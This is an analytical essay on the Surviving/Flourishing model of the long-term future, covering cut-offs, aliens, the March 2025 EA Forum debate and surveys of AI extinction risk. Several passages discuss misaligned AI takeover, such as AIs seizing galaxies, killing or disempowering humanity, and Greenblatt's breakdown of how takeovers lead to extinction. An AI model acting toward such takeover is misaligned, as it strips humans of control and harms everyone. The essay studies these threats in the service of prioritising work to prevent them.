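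Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of Forethought's essays with MacAskill, warns against taking these low numbers to mean that a future is empty. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he points out that the joy, freedom and discovery in a "near-zero world" would be real, and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far. He is right about how to read the scale, but this also makes "Surviving" a strange name for getting above 0.001 on it.

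### Futures worse than nothing

A future full of suffering also counts as Surviving, because a value such as −0.5 falls outside the range that the model treats as near zero. MacAskill and Trammell say explicitly that s-risks affect F.

The mathematics works only with this rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a future worth −0.5, and an 80% chance of a future worth 0.2. The expected value is 0.11. If the future worth −0.5 counts as Surviving, S is 0.9 and F is about 0.12, and their product is the correct 0.11. If it counts as not Surviving, S is 0.8 and F is 0.2, and their product is 0.16, which is too high because the calculation leaves out the suffering in that future.

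The model also assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, raising S would make things worse. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, a reader called JackM argued that this gives work on Flourishing an advantage, because survival might be bad, whereas promoting flourishing is much more robustly good. Ben West replied that it is hard to find actions that reliably promote flourishing. For example, giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm, but they could soon outnumber humans so heavily that humans would lose power.

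MacAskill agreed with JackM's main point but accepted that any particular attempt to promote Flourishing might not be robust. The advantage JackM describes is partly a matter of definition. F measures how good the surviving futures are, so raising F improves the future as long as we have some chance of Surviving. This definition doesn't help identify which actions would raise F.

Forethought's essays say little about negative futures. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

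### The caveat about AI takeover

The possibility of aliens creates another problem for the model. In the earlier example, a worthless AI took galaxies that aliens might have used well, which made the takeover worth −0.1. That is far enough below 0 to count as Surviving, so everyone who tries to prevent such a takeover would be working on Flourishing.

This would make Flourishing look more important just by moving most AI safety work into it. MacAskill and Trammell write that they don't mean to argue for Flourishing "simply by reclassifying attempts to prevent AI takeover". So when they compare Flourishing with preventing this kind of takeover, they propose measuring value from a different zero point: a universe in which AIs that feel nothing have spread through space in pursuit of some worthless goal, such as making paperclips. A worthless takeover is then worth 0 again and counts as a failure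 to Survive.

The new zero point also has a strange consequence, which is that total extinction would count as Surviving. If all intelligent life from Earth died out, the aliens could still use the galaxies, and the universe would be 0.1 better than after the takeover, so extinction would no longer be worth nearly 0. MacAskill and Trammell can avoid this result by using the new zero only for the comparison they had in mind. But if aliens would make good use of the galaxies, no single zero point can make both extinction and a worthless takeover count as failures to Survive.

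Aliens also make F lower than it first appears, because some of what we achieve replaces what they would have achieved. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and the expected one 0.1, and that aliens would otherwise use half of our resources as well as we are expected to. MacAskill and Trammell's formula, which assumes that the two civilisations divide the resources both would have used, subtracts 0.025 from each value, so F falls from 10% to about 7.7%. Other species on Earth might build a civilisation after a pandemic that killed every human. MacAskill and Trammell think this is more likely than not, and conclude that S is higher than people commonly suppose.

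### Thirty-six times as large

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model by supposing that S is 80% and F is 10%, which gives the future an expected value of 0.08. Completely solving the problem of survival would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Completely solving the problem of flourishing would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times as large, so they describe non-Flourishing as a problem 36 times greater in scale.

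Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the 20% risk of not Surviving. Adding one percentage point to F is worth 0.008, eight times as much as adding one to S.

The next table adds the three other pairs of figures that Forethought gives as a reasonable range.

| S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
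| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Non-Flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is higher than F, so the argument doesn't require survival to be likely. If F is 10%, there is more to gain from improving Flourishing than from improving Surviving, even when the chance of Surviving is only 50%.

Scale measures how much is at stake, and nobody expects to capture all of it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that non-Flourishing is about 100 times greater in scale, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. The differences in neglectedness and difficulty roughly cancel, so their case depends heavily on scale.

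Their argument about neglectedness also shows how easily the ordinary meaning of "survival" can replace the technical one. They calculate that Americans would together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. This shows how much people want to stay alive, but not that they would pay nearly as much to avoid a pleasant future worth less than 0.001. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in a footnote that people also badly want to avoid living under a tyranny, but many tyrannies would count as Surviving.

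### When S and F are connected

Surviving and Flourishing may not be independent. A world that comes close to catastrophe is probably badly run, so preventing the catastrophe may save a future that was not going to be very good. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. On average, the future we saved is then worth only 1.9% of the best feasible one.

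They compare this with an average of 10% and conclude that raising S is about five times less valuable than it seemed. But they define F as an average over the futures in which we Survive, and well-run worlds Survive more often. F therefore starts at about 12%, and the difference is slightly more than sixfold.

Surviving and Flourishing could also conflict. A reader called Larks pointed out that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. MacAskill replied that competition has worked well for reasons that may not apply once advanced AI is developed. He said he was torn about whether power should be centralised, but that his starting point strongly favoured spreading it out.

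If survival is unlikely, F becomes harder to estimate. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely (I)*, an online essay, argues that the few surviving worlds would then mostly be strange ones, in which, for example, terrorists had destroyed the data centres or civilisation had collapsed before anyone built dangerous AI. Moving power from AI companies to governments might raise F if we survived because governments were unexpectedly sensible, but might lower it if we survived because they blundered into a nuclear war that halted AI development. The essay concludes that people who think survival is unlikely shouldn't focus on flourishing, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones.

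### Moving the cut-off

S and F both depend on where the cut-off is. The figures in the following example are invented:

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent dystopia | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Mediocre future | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Very good future | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The expected value is 0.135. To compare the two problems, suppose that "solving survival" raises the value of every future at or below the cut-off to the average value of those above it. "Solving flourishing" raises the value of every future above the cut-off to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

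If only extinction counts as failure, the other 80% of futures are worth about 0.169 on average. Solving survival raises the expected value from 0.135 to 0.169, a gain of 0.034. Solving flourishing raises it to 0.8, a gain of 0.665, which is about 20 times as large. MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off of 0.001 gives the same result, because none of these futures is worth between 0 and 0.001.

Suppose that the permanent dystopia also counts as failure, as it would for Bostrom. The futures above the cut-off together have a probability of 50% and are worth 0.24 on average. If the mediocre future also counts as failure, only the very good future remains above the cut-off.

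| What counts as failure | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Larger problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only 0 | 0.034 | 0.665 | Flourishing, by about 20 to 1 |
| 0.05 and below | 0.105 | 0.38 | Flourishing, by about 3.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 and below | 0.665 | 0.02 | Survival, by about 33 to 1 |

The four futures and their probabilities are the same in every row. Most of the possible gain comes from improving the dystopia and the mediocre future, which together have a probability of 70%. This improvement counts as flourishing under the lowest cut-off and as survival under the highest.

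An action's value doesn't depend on the cut-off either. Suppose an action makes the very good future one percentage point more likely and the mediocre future one point less likely. This raises the expected value by 0.007 wherever we put the cut-off. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides an action's value into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. The whole 0.007 is trajectory impact if only a future worth 0 counts as a catastrophe, but existential impact if a future worth 0.1 also counts.

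Comparing Surviving with Flourishing matters to people who use the scale of a problem to decide where to look for good actions, or who want to give to only one of the two aims. Someone who already knew the value of each available action would have little use for the comparison, because they could just choose the best one.

MacAskill and Trammell would probably defend a low cut-off on the grounds that a higher one makes the model less accurate, because S × F leaves out the value of futures that count as failures. If only 0 counts as a failure, S is 0.8, F is about 0.169, and their product is the true expected value, 0.135. A cut-off of 0.05 reduces the product to 0.12, which is 11% too low, and a cut-off of 0.1 reduces it to 0.08, which is 41% too low. They could also say that a high cut-off departs too far from the ordinary meaning of "survival", since a civilisation that achieves a tenth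 of everything possible has surely survived.

These are good reasons not to use a cut-off of 0.1 in this model. But the model needs a low cut-off to be accurate only because it has just two factors. The gains in the table are exact for all three cut-offs, because the calculation includes the value of the failed futures.

A low cut-off can also be accurate and still give an unstable answer. In one hypothetical case, there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a future worth 0.8, and a 70% chance that humanity locks in a pleasant but limited society worth 0.0011. The limited society is just above MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off, so S is 80% and F is about 10%, as in their own example. Flourishing is then the larger problem by about 36 to 1.

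Now suppose the limited society is worth 0.0009. The expected value of the future falls only from 0.0808 to 0.0806. But the limited society now counts as a failure to Survive, so S drops to 10% and F rises to 80%. Survival becomes the larger problem, again by about 36 to 1. In both cases, S × F is within 1% of the expected value.

This matters because some likely futures may be worth close to 0.001. MacAskill places today's world and a common-sense utopia near the bottom of the scale, and nobody can estimate the value of such futures to the third decimal place. Someone who agrees with him that humanity will probably settle for very little could therefore call that a problem of flourishing or of survival, depending on whether they put the value just above or just below 0.001. MacAskill and Trammell didn't want to win the argument by reclassifying AI takeover, and nobody should win it by reclassifying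 mediocre futures either.

### Surviving this century and lasting safety

Surviving also covers only the years until 2100. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, JackM objected that longtermists really care about "existential security", a persistent, long-term reduction in existential risk. Without it, he argued, humanity would still be on course for extinction and would miss out on most of the future. He thought existential security was much harder to achieve than getting through the century, so we might be further from solving survival than MacAskill suggests.

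MacAskill replied that later risk makes no difference to the comparison, because it reduces the value of raising S and of raising F by the same proportion. If civilisation has only a 10% chance of lasting after 2100, both are worth a tenth as much as they would be if it were sure to last.

His comparison is right under his own definition, but JackM's definition gives a different result. If S is 80%, F is 10% and the chance of lasting after 2100 is 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.008. If "survival" includes lasting safety, its probability is 8%. Survival is then the larger problem, because raising its probability to 100% would increase the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.092, while raising F to 100% would increase it to 0.08, a gain of 0.072.

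MacAskill answers that later risk is probably much lower. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks that if civilisation survives, the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI. If the chance of lasting after 2100 is 50%, flourishing is again the larger problem, but by 6 to 1 instead of 36 to 1.

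MacAskill also thinks that if we can reduce later risk, doing so will look more like promoting Flourishing than Survival. His example is making human decisions wiser, more competent and more reflective. People who decide well are more likely to avoid later disasters and to use the future well, so this work would raise both F and the chance of lasting.

Another reader, Arepo, suggested that settling other planets would do more for long-term safety than trying to increase wisdom, and that this doesn't look much like work on flourishing. A simple calculation supports his first point. If one planet faces a 0.2% risk of destruction every year, it has almost no chance of lasting 100,000 years. Two planets with the same annual risk, independent of each other and each able to replace the other immediately, would have about a 67% chance. The risks might not be independent, since a hostile AI could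 reach both planets.

Lasting safety could also make the future worse. JackM mentioned that humanity might achieve it through mass surveillance like that in Orwell's *1984*. Shulman's list of reasons for optimism includes AI police that would enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This system would greatly reduce later risk, but it would also be a lock-in, and its effect on F would depend on what else the police enforced.

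## The March 2025 forum debate on extinction and better futures

Under MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off, total extinction and a worthless AI takeover both count as failures to Survive. In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, voted on a similar comparison, but under a rule that put these two outcomes on opposite sides. Some voters followed the rule and others used the ordinary meaning of "extinction", so people with the same priorities could vote at opposite ends of the scale.

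### The statement and its footnotes

Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, asked users whether they agreed that, on the margin, work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The vote ran from 17 to 23 March, according to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Users placed their icons on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could add a comment. Tremlett (2025) collected these comments in *Discussion Thread*.

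Three footnotes defined the terms. "On the margin" meant that voters should consider where the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two would do the most good. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that began on Earth, because Tremlett thought most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. The third footnote restricted the second kind of work to ways of improving the future other than reducing extinction risk. Without this restriction, somebody who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to vote in the middle.

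In *Announcing*, Tremlett added that extinction was far narrower than existential risk. Futures that are irreversibly bad but not empty, such as one ruled by an immortal dictator or one stuck forever in pre-industrial scarcity, belonged on the "value of the future" side. Almost everything besides extinction that Bostrom and Ord included in their definitions of existential catastrophe therefore counted against the statement.

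The table compares this rule with the ordinary meaning of the word.

| Work aimed at preventing | Side under the footnote | Side if "extinction" means that humans die out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic that ends intelligent life on Earth for good | Extinction | Extinction |
| An AI takeover that kills everyone | Value of the future | Extinction |
| An AI takeover that leaves people alive | Value of the future | Value of the future |
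| A permanent human dictatorship | Value of the future | Value of the future |

The only difference is in the second row, but that difference matters. Many people work on AI safety mainly because they fear that AI will kill everyone. Under the footnote, the AI would count as a survivor, so these people would count as working on the value of the future.

MacAskill expected this to confuse voters. He pointed out that someone could strongly favour "increasing the value of futures where we survive" and mean that the most important thing is to stop superintelligence from killing every human. He thought the footnote's definition was conceptually the cleanest, but doubted that many people who properly understood the statement would agree with it.

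### What the voters did

Votes on the forum ranged from 100% disagree through 0% to 100% agree. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, voted 86% disagree. He wrote that existential risk from AI deserves most attention, and that work on it is almost all about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. Another user, Robi Rahman, asked whether Cotton-Barratt had put his icon at the wrong end by mistake, and Tremlett explained that he had not.

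William Kiely, by contrast, ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly in favour. He objected that it "completely changes the meaning of the statement", since AI could take over and kill every human without this counting as extinction. Kiely and Cotton-Barratt may still agree about what people should do. If both would give the next donation to preventing an AI takeover, they are on opposite sides only because of the footnote.

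Other voters seem to have used the ordinary meaning without mentioning it. One who voted 93% agree gave no reason except being very worried about AI and thinking that it might arrive soon. Mikhail Samin, who voted 100% agree, argued that if AI kills us we lose nearly all the value the future could have had. These are reasons to agree only if being killed by AI counts as extinction. (Samin might also think that such an AI would be worthless, but under the footnote a worthless AI is still a survivor.)

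Tejas Subramaniam ended up at 7% agree, close to the middle, mainly because much of the risk from AI seemed to involve disempowering humanity without killing everyone, so alignment work at least partly improves futures in which we survive. Jelle Donders voted 14% disagree, but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had contrasted *existential* risk with helping humanity thrive. Both decided how to classify AI takeover before comparing the two priorities.

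Supporters of halting AI development took opposite sides in the debate. Greg Colbourn, the donor who wants a moratorium on AI development, argued for the extinction side because he expects AI to kill everyone soon. Alistair Stewart also supports a pause but voted 93% disagree. When Colbourn asked how he reconciled the two, Stewart said he wants a pause much more to prevent intense suffering than to prevent extinction, though he thinks talking about existential risk is a better way to win public support.

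Peter Wildeford, who voted 43% disagree, doubted that the two sides were as distinct as people think. He wrote that human extinction would be very hard to bring about, and that much ordinary policy work on global catastrophes deals with many threats besides extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva criticized the whole event. He saw no clear benefit in settling the question, because few projects predictably serve one side and not the other. He also worried that publicly debating trade-offs between extinction and other harms would make participants look out of touch. A post on the forum's page for the debate week partly answers his first objection by arguing that some activities could improve the future without making survival much more likely.

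Many votes had nothing to do with definitions. Several people agreed with the statement because they didn't think anyone knew how to improve the distant future. Others disagreed because they expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, or because they saw no value in creating extra happy people. Nick Laing's vote did depend on a definition, but of improving the future rather than of extinction. He broadly agreed with the statement, but said he would probably switch sides if ordinary work on global health and animal welfare counted as improving the future.

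A vote like this can't show which kind of work is better, or what longtermists in general believe, because it includes only the forum users who noticed it and wanted to take part. The organisers have judged these debate weeks by how many people voted and how many changed their minds. *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* reports that an earlier debate attracted 558 voters against a goal of 50, and that 53 people changed their minds against a goal of 25. The format was meant to get people to think about a question, and these figures show that it does.

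The average vote would be hard to interpret even if every forum user had taken part. Suppose two people both want the next donation to go to preventing AI takeover. One counts a takeover as extinction and votes 80% agree, and the other follows the footnote and votes 80% disagree. Their average is 0%, which looks like indecision, though they agree about the donation.

The comments are better evidence than the votes. A few clear cases are enough to show that people read the statement in incompatible ways, so it doesn't matter much that the commenters were self-selected. But the comments can't show how common each reading was, since most voters in these debates may never explain their votes. In another of the forum's debates, on animal welfare and global health, only 146 of 564 voters commented.

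### From less than 1% to 90%

At the online discussion Tremlett hosted on the first day, Fin Moorhouse asked the guests how likely they thought it was that Earth-originating intelligent life would go extinct this century. His own estimate was much less than 1%. He could hardly imagine AI causing a catastrophe that left "only charred ruins", without even the AI, and he thought other causes, such as asteroids, were unlikely.

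Moorhouse concluded that if the risk is below 1%, removing it would raise the future's expected value by only about 1%. A future worth 0.28 would gain less than 0.003. He voted 64% disagree, and also suspected that most work on existential risk was not aimed at extinction in this sense.

MacAskill tentatively gave a higher figure, 1–5%, but he was estimating the chance that we pass his point of no return this century. His estimate therefore includes a pandemic in 2060 after which no technological species ever re-emerges, even if other life continues for hundreds of millions of years.

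Colbourn put the risk of extinction at about 90%, unless governments enforce a global moratorium on superintelligent AI. The figure depends on his view that AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. He compared a rogue superintelligence to a virus, which may be alive but which nobody hopes will inherit the Earth. If AI doesn't count as a survivor, the risk of extinction becomes the risk that AI wipes out the biosphere.

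These figures differ partly because people were measuring different things. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 0.5% chance that all intelligence on Earth, including AI, is destroyed this century, and a 30% chance that unfeeling AI kills everyone and survives. Their estimate of extinction risk is 0.5% if the AI counts as a survivor and 30.5% if it doesn't, even though their beliefs about what will happen are the same.

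But definitions can't explain the whole gap. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of unfeeling AI killing everyone can't raise their estimate to nearly 90% by changing what counts as a survivor. Colbourn also thinks that every current method of making AI safe falls far short of what controlling a superintelligence would require, and many of the other participants were more hopeful. A reader can't tell from the two numbers alone how much of the gap came from this disagreement.

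People who accepted the footnote also disagreed about how likely extinction was. Matthew Barnett put the chance of total extinction this century at around 1%, because complex life has recovered from every mass extinction so far and humans can live in almost any climate. Another user replied that we may soon have technology that could destroy all intelligence, and that nobody can be confident we will develop the means to protect it in time. This is a better objection than pointing to AI takeover, since it applies even if AI counts as a survivor. Cotton-Barratt similarly thought the risk of literal extinction came mostly from future wars.

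Colbourn suggested a short survey alongside the vote, asking how likely people thought extinction was and whether they expected AI successors to matter morally. He thought many people who disagreed with the statement would change their minds if they shared his view that the chance of extinction within five years was above 50%. The second question would have separated voters who doubted that AI would kill us from those who expected it to but didn't call that extinction.

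### Attempts to repair the wording

Users started asking about the definition almost two weeks before the vote. Ryan Greenblatt, who ranked misaligned takeover below the destruction of all life on Earth, guessed that about a third of takeovers would kill basically everyone within a century. He wrote in a comment on *Announcing* that his answer depended on whether the remaining takeovers also counted as extinction. Siebe Rozendal had the opposite worry from Kiely's. He thought the statement was too focused on humans, because happy AIs might spread through space after humans were gone. Tremlett pointed out that the footnote already covered such AIs.

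Dan Keys pointed out that the work that does most to prevent extinction might also do most to improve the futures in which we survive, just as driving carefully protects you both from dying in a crash and from living with terrible injuries. In that case, anyone judging the statement would be comparing one thing with itself, a problem that no definition of extinction could solve. He suggested asking whether work on preventing extinction does the most to increase the value of the future.

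Tremlett considered this but kept the original statement, partly because people might already be writing essays about it. He advised voters to classify work by the main source of its value. Anyone who valued preventing AI takeover mostly because it avoids extinction should agree with the statement, and anyone who valued it mostly for another reason, such as keeping the future democratic, should disagree. This advice covers projects with two benefits, but voters still had to know whether a takeover that kills everyone counts as extinction, which was what had confused them.

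After Kiely's complaint, Tremlett proposed changing the footnote to take account of moral value. Under the new wording, a world of morally valuable digital minds would still count as survival, but a takeover by AI that wasn't conscious or morally valuable would count as extinction if humans died out. Much of AI safety would then have counted as preventing extinction, as Kiely expected.

Cotton-Barratt didn't like building a judgement about value into the question. He thought people who believe in objective moral facts could at least treat the question as having an answer, but people who don't might disagree for ever about which worlds were extinct. He also asked whether we would count as having survived in a world run by AI that is mostly worthless but has a small amount of moral value in one of its parts.

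His second objection is stronger. Tremlett could have answered it by setting a minimum value, as MacAskill and Trammell later did with their cut-off of 0.001. But then voters would have had to estimate an AI civilisation's value before they could tell which side of the debate it fell on, and the debate was supposed to be about whether that kind of value is worth working on.

Tyler John suggested a different contrast, between ensuring that humans have final control over AI and ensuring that they do good things with it. He called this far from perfect. The contrast clearly covers AI safety but leaves out preventing pandemics and making an AI-run future less bad.

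### MacAskill's four activities

MacAskill preferred to divide the work more finely. He listed four activities, which he said were not exhaustive, and gave each a short name:

- "Future at all" means ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future.
- "Better human futures" means improving the futures that humans control.
- "Better AI futures" means improving the futures that AI controls.
- "More human futures" means making it more likely that humans are in control.

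He expected more interesting disagreement about which of these four matters most than about whether the first matters more than the rest.

A formula makes the differences between them easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that intelligent life from Earth has a future, and *h* the chance that humans control it if it does. Let *V*ₕ be the average value of the futures that humans control and *V*ₐ the average value of those that AI controls. Then

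expected value = *p* × (*h* × *V*ₕ + (1 − *h*) × *V*ₐ)

Each activity raises one of the four quantities. The debate's framing put *p* on one side and the other three on the other.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that *p* is 98%, *h* is 70%, *V*ₕ is 0.4 and *V*ₐ is 0.05, which makes the expected value about 0.289. A donor can pay for one of the following improvements.

| Activity | What the donation would change | Gain in expected value |
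| --- | --- | --- |
| Future at all | *p* rises from 98% to 98.1% | 0.0003 |
| More human futures | *h* rises from 70% to 71% | 0.0034 |
| Better human futures | *V*ₕ rises from 0.4 to 0.403 | 0.0021 |
| Better AI futures | *V*ₐ rises from 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.0029 |

The donor should choose "More human futures". Under the footnote, this means disagreeing with the statement, because the best option on the extinction side is worth less than a tenth as much. Cotton-Barratt proposed a different division, with "Future at all" and "More human futures" on one side and the two kinds of better future on the other. The donor should then agree with the statement while making the same donation, because the best option is now on the first side.

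Another advantage of Cotton-Barratt's division is that it makes Colbourn's doubt about AI successors mostly harmless. Suppose that there is a 90% chance that unfeeling AI kills everyone, and that humans otherwise keep control. Someone who doesn't count the AI as life would say that *p* is 10%, while someone who does would say that *p* is 100%, *h* is 10% and *V*ₐ is 0. Both get an expected value of a tenth of *V*ₕ. They would give different names to the work of preventing this outcome, but Cotton-Barratt's division puts that work on the same side under either name.

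The division also lets voters understand the question before they decide which AIs have moral value, though they still need a view on this to choose an answer. If the AI's future would be better than ours, so that *V*ₐ is greater than *V*ₕ, then making human control more likely lowers expected value. Someone who thinks conscious machines would run things better than we do can say so directly, without having to argue that our deaths would not count as extinction.

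The four activities remove the confusion that led Kiely and Cotton-Barratt to opposite ends of the scale, as long as people keep them separate or say how they are combining them. Some projects are still hard to classify. One reader who liked the list noted that realistic projects often serve several of the four at once, though he still thought it worth asking which one a plan should aim at. Preventing an engineered pandemic, for example, might save the only technological species that Earth will ever have, or it might prevent another species from taking our place in fifty million years. In the second case, the project affects who controls the future, and "More human futures" means fewer futures for a species such as gorillas, which nobody in the debate had proposed trying to improve.

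Human control is harder to distinguish from AI control. A permanent human dictatorship clearly leaves humans in control, so preventing one improves human futures. But if people lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a campaign to keep human officials in charge of government departments might either improve human futures or make them more likely, depending on how much control people would otherwise have left.

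## Risk estimates and public support under different definitions

MacAskill and Trammell's comparison needs an estimate of S, the chance that nothing this century locks in a near-zero future, but most published estimates measure something else. When MacAskill launched the series on the EA Forum, he wrote that most people think we will probably Survive, and cited three estimates: about a 4% risk of extinction from the forecasting website Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records), and a 16% total existential risk this century from Ord.

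The superforecasters took part in a 2022 tournament that counted humanity as extinct by 2100 if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Ord's figure is his own judgement from 2020 and includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. The table compares these estimates with MacAskill's, using two cases from earlier sections: comfortable human life under a worthless AI, and a cruel empire worth 5% of the best feasible future.

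| Estimate | What it measures | Risk | Includes comfortable life under a worthless AI? | Includes the cruel empire? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | Human extinction | About 4% | No | No |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction | 1% | No | No |
| Ord | Destruction of humanity's potential | 16% | Yes | Probably |
| MacAskill | A locked-in near-zero future | A little under 20% | Yes | No |

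The risk of not Surviving could be lower than the risk of extinction, because AI successors might flourish after humans die out. It could also be higher than Ord's figure. If humanity irrevocably settled for a pleasant society worth less than 0.001, it would fail to Survive, but Ord might not call this a catastrophe if he thought such a society was nearly as good as any other.

The choice of risk estimate changes the size of MacAskill's result. If F is 10%, solving flourishing is worth 891 times as much as solving survival when the risk is 1%, 216 times as much when it is 4%, and about 47 times as much when it is 16%. Flourishing remains the larger problem in all three cases. MacAskill told a reader that he had not meant to put much weight on the superforecasters.

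Combining a survival figure based on one definition with a flourishing figure based on another also gives the wrong expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction, a 19% chance of a worthless AI takeover, and an 80% chance of a future worth 0.1 on average. The expected value is 0.08. Someone who used the 99% chance of avoiding extinction as S but kept F at 10% would get 0.099, because this treats the takeover as also worth 0.1. With S at 99%, F has to be about 8.1% to give the correct value.

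Readers of MacAskill's post mostly had other complaints about the three figures. One objected that Ord's estimate and the tournament were several years old, and that prediction markets are poorly suited to such questions. Another quoted the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who points out that predicting no change is a good habit for short-term questions but can fail badly over a century. These are reasons to doubt the figures as estimates of extinction or existential risk, but we could not determine S even from perfectly accurate forecasts of extinction.

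### The survey of AI researchers

In the introduction to the series, Forethought writes that the view that we have more than an 80% chance of Surviving "seems widely-held". A footnote cites the superforecasters' tournament, a series of Metaculus questions and a large survey of AI researchers in support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's results. The 2,778 researchers who took part in autumn 2023 had recently published at six leading venues, and they made up about 15% of those contacted. Their answers date from the first year after ChatGPT's release and may not reflect what researchers think now.

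Some respondents answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the stated cause and whether they had a time limit.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median in 2022 (respondents) | Median in 2023 (respondents) | Mean in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
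| Future AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) | 14.4% |

None of the three questions separates extinction from disempowerment. Two researchers who both answered 10% might disagree about whether anyone would be left alive. A fourth question asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" effects, a category whose example was human extinction. That category doesn't isolate extinction either, since respondents could include any outcome they considered similarly bad.

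Grace and colleagues nevertheless present the answers under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Readers who see only the heading and the medians will think 5% is the chance that everyone dies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the survey's framing, reports both parts of the question but puts disempowerment in brackets.

The medians are also inconsistent with each other. The second event in the table has a median twice as high as the first, but it can't be more likely, because any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Different people answered the two questions, but they were randomly assigned, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

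A difference of a few percentage points between answers to two differently worded questions may therefore reflect only the wording. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds for other unlikely events.

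### Newer estimates

The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when they wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. Two studies from 2026 reused the 2023 question, still combining extinction and disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. But they had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and their version of the question added a condition about AI developing unimpeded.

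Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, posed the question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle nine tenths of the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys. So their agreement isn't evidence that 10% is right, and it also doesn't show how they would divide the 10% between extinction and disempowerment.

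In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute separates deaths from political change. It asked experts, superforecasters and the public about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. Another question was about democracies backsliding in the ten largest economies. Neither question measures existential risk, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people and voters could later restore a damaged democracy.

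Risk estimates can be much lower for extinction than for mass death. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives median estimates of 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years. Their medians for extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.4%.

Some individual researchers now give estimates for extinction specifically, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may not be the most pessimistic of the three, because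 he might expect regulation.

Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. This estimate is more useful here because it gives the chance of extinction given a loss of control. He attributes about 15 percentage points to AIs expanding their industry without regard for people, 5 to killing during the takeover and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead. In Redwood Research's notes, extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. People who agree to have their minds uploaded count as alive, but anyone the AI changes into a completely different person without consent counts as dead.

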